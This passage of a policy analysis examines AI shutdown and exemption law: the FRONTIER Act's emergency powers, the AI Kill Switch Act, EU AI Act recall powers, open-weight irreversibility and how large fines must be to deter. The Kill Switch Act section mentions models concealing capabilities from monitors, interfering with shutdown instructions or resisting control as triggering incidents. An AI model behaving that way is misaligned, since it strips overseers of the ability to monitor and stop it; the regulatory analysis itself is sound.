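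After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, developers have reason to want a single procedure with a hearing and access to a court. But the FRONTIER Act could obstruct an exemption law, because it would let only the Secretary of Commerce, and not the president or any other federal official, restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Board revoked an exemption because a model had become immediately dangerous, the developer could argue that the Board had no power to act on that ground. A drafter can avoid this by letting the Board revoke whenever the evidence no longer supports the certificate. The clause should also name the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, because the bill accepts other powers that expressly refer to that section.

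### Whether "imminent" comes too late

In the invented case, the yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 works out to about 1 in 3.65 million on any given day, which few people would call imminent.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which may be wider than the ordinary meaning of "imminent". A Secretary could argue that a constant yearly risk is present today. But on that reading "imminent" would add almost nothing to "catastrophic risk", and courts usually try to give every word some effect. A Secretary who expected a lawsuit would probably wait for a more specific threat.

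Waiting works only for catastrophes with warning signs. Suppose one in five has them, and the Secretary stops every one of those. The emergency power would then reduce the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,500 a year, which is still eight times the floor. To reach the floor, the Secretary would need timely warning of nine in ten catastrophes.

An emergency power is still worth having because it covers every frontier model, including those that passed the ordinary review. But the Board should suspend an exemption certificate earlier, when the evidence no longer shows that the risk is within the limit, without having to prove that a disaster is near. The Board will sometimes suspend a harmless product on a false alarm, but the holder can still go through the ordinary review.

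### Shutdown powers in Congress and Brussels

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Several of the listed incidents can come before any harm, such as a model concealing a capability from a monitoring system or interfering with a shutdown instruction, so this trigger is not necessarily later than "imminent". Other unintended conduct counts once it causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, well below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The bill is therefore better suited to a model that resists control than to one that helps a terrorist, because misuse would probably not trigger the shutdown power until people had died. It also excludes incidents during structured testing.

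The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to cut off a user, stop a model from running or shut it down completely. Without those means, an order to do any of these things would have little effect. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who argues that developers able to shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers. If he is right, some companies will build these controls without being required to, but a company racing its competitors may postpone them.

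A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The department's delay would leave the restriction in place, whereas under the FRONTIER Act delay could end one. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company might claim that a Homeland Security shutdown was about imminent catastrophic risk and so fell under the Secretary of Commerce's authority.

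The European Commission already has powers of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model even if danger isn't imminent. A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that it could do so "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

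The Commission started with milder measures. In late August it sent developers formal questions about how they secure their models and monitor them after release. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it needn't rely on what companies tell it. But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect. A unit that small can't watch every model closely, so it will depend heavily on incident reports.

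### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation works when a model runs on its developer's servers, but has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them, but not someone unconnected to them who had downloaded the weights before the order was issued.

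Suppose the Board certifies a model's added risk of catastrophic harm at 1 in 100,000 a year and learns six months later that the true figure is 1 in 1,000. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the Board revokes the exemption after the public has faced a total risk of about 1 in 2,000. If the developer has published the weights and people use them for 20 years at the same yearly risk, the total is about 1 in 50, or 40 times as high.

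Irreversible steps therefore need approval beforehand. The FRONTIER Act would treat publishing a model's weights as a "substantial modification", for which the developer would have to publish a report before or at the time of release but would not need approval. An exemption law could let the developer sell access through its own servers under the first certificate and require a second one before it published the weights. When issuing the second certificate, the Board would have to assume that it could never revoke it.

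This would delay open-source developers, whose users want the weights from the start, and outside researchers, who find flaws by examining the weights. The Board could limit the delay by requiring the second certificate only for models above a capability threshold. It could also give vetted researchers early access on secure computers. Running the model on the developer's servers first would show how people try to misuse it and how often the filters fail.

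### What a fine has to cost

Suppose the developer in the invented case ignores the refusal of its full exemption and releases its model anyway. It gains $1 billion a year, or about $2.74 million a day. If *F* is the daily fine and *q* is the chance that the government detects the violation and collects the money, the fine deters a developer that cares only about profit when:

*q* × *F* > $2.74 million

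| Maximum daily fine | What it punishes | Chance of detection and payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Breaking the FRONTIER Act's reporting or verification rules | Even certainty isn't enough |
| $2 million | Most violations of the AI Kill Switch Act | Even certainty isn't enough |
| $10 million | Defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | More than 27% |
| $20 million | Violating the AI Kill Switch Act's emergency provisions | More than 14% |

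A developer certain to pay a fine of $1 million a day would still keep $1.74 million a day. Fines for separate violations can add up, so three violations at once would cost $3 million a day, but even that deters only if the chance of being caught and made to pay exceeds 91%.

The calculation assumes that the fine covers every day of the violation. If it covered only the days after the government served an order, the developer could hide the violation for a year, make $1 billion, stop when the order arrived and pay nothing. The law should fine the developer from the first day of the violation and take away the profit. A maximum fine based on revenue doesn't solve this by itself. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's 3% maximum is $300 million, about 110 days of profit in this example.

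The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) suggests a different standard, a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of having to pay it. The expected harm in the invented case is $10 million a year, or about $27,000 a day, so $1 million a day is more than enough if the chance of paying exceeds about 3%. But a developer would compare a fine set this way with its profit and break the rule, which would turn the floor back into pure balancing. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which people may pay to do something, from a sanction for doing what the law forbids. Since a floor forbids the release, the fine has to exceed the profit even when the expected harm is small.

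Governments can also raise the chance of detection by rewarding whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. A similar reward could persuade an engineer to report a hidden violation, though it might also tempt employees to wait for the fine to grow.

### Losses larger than the company

A fine cannot take more from a company than the company is worth. A developer worth $20 billion can therefore lose at most $20 billion in a $100 billion catastrophe. If such a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the developer's expected annual loss is $2 million, while the expected annual loss to everyone is $10 million. The economist Steven Shavell described this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A fine imposed after the disaster could also take money from the victims, who would be claiming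 the same assets. Penalties therefore have to apply to earlier violations, such as hiding an incident or disabling a filter, while the company can still pay.

Prison deters managers differently from fines because a company can't take the punishment for them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a person who wilfully violated an emergency order could get up to 10 years. Wilfulness is hard to prove when an AI agent did the damage without being told to. LawAI's commentary proposes that Congress extend the main federal hacking law to developers who recklessly cause break-ins through their agents. American law sometimes goes further and holds executives strictly liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and hadn't. Strict liability makes executives more attentive,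 but it can also discourage good people from taking the job. Recklessness is probably a better standard for most violations of an exemption, along with a duty to look for incidents so that managers gain nothing by staying ignorant.

A bond makes payment more certain. The developer deposits, say, $500 million before the exemption begins and forfeits the money if it breaks a condition. Losing the deposit would offset about six months of the profit in the invented case, and the government wouldn't have to collect the money afterwards. But someone still has to detect the breach, and a university or a new company might not be able to raise the deposit.

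Insurance can cover losses larger than one company's assets. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site, and after a serious accident at any reactor they would all have to contribute to a common fund. The cover and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and the shared liability gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. AI developers could form a similar pool, which might make them quicker to report a reckless rival. A pool as large as the nuclear one would still cover less than a sixth of the $100 billion catastrophe in the invented case.
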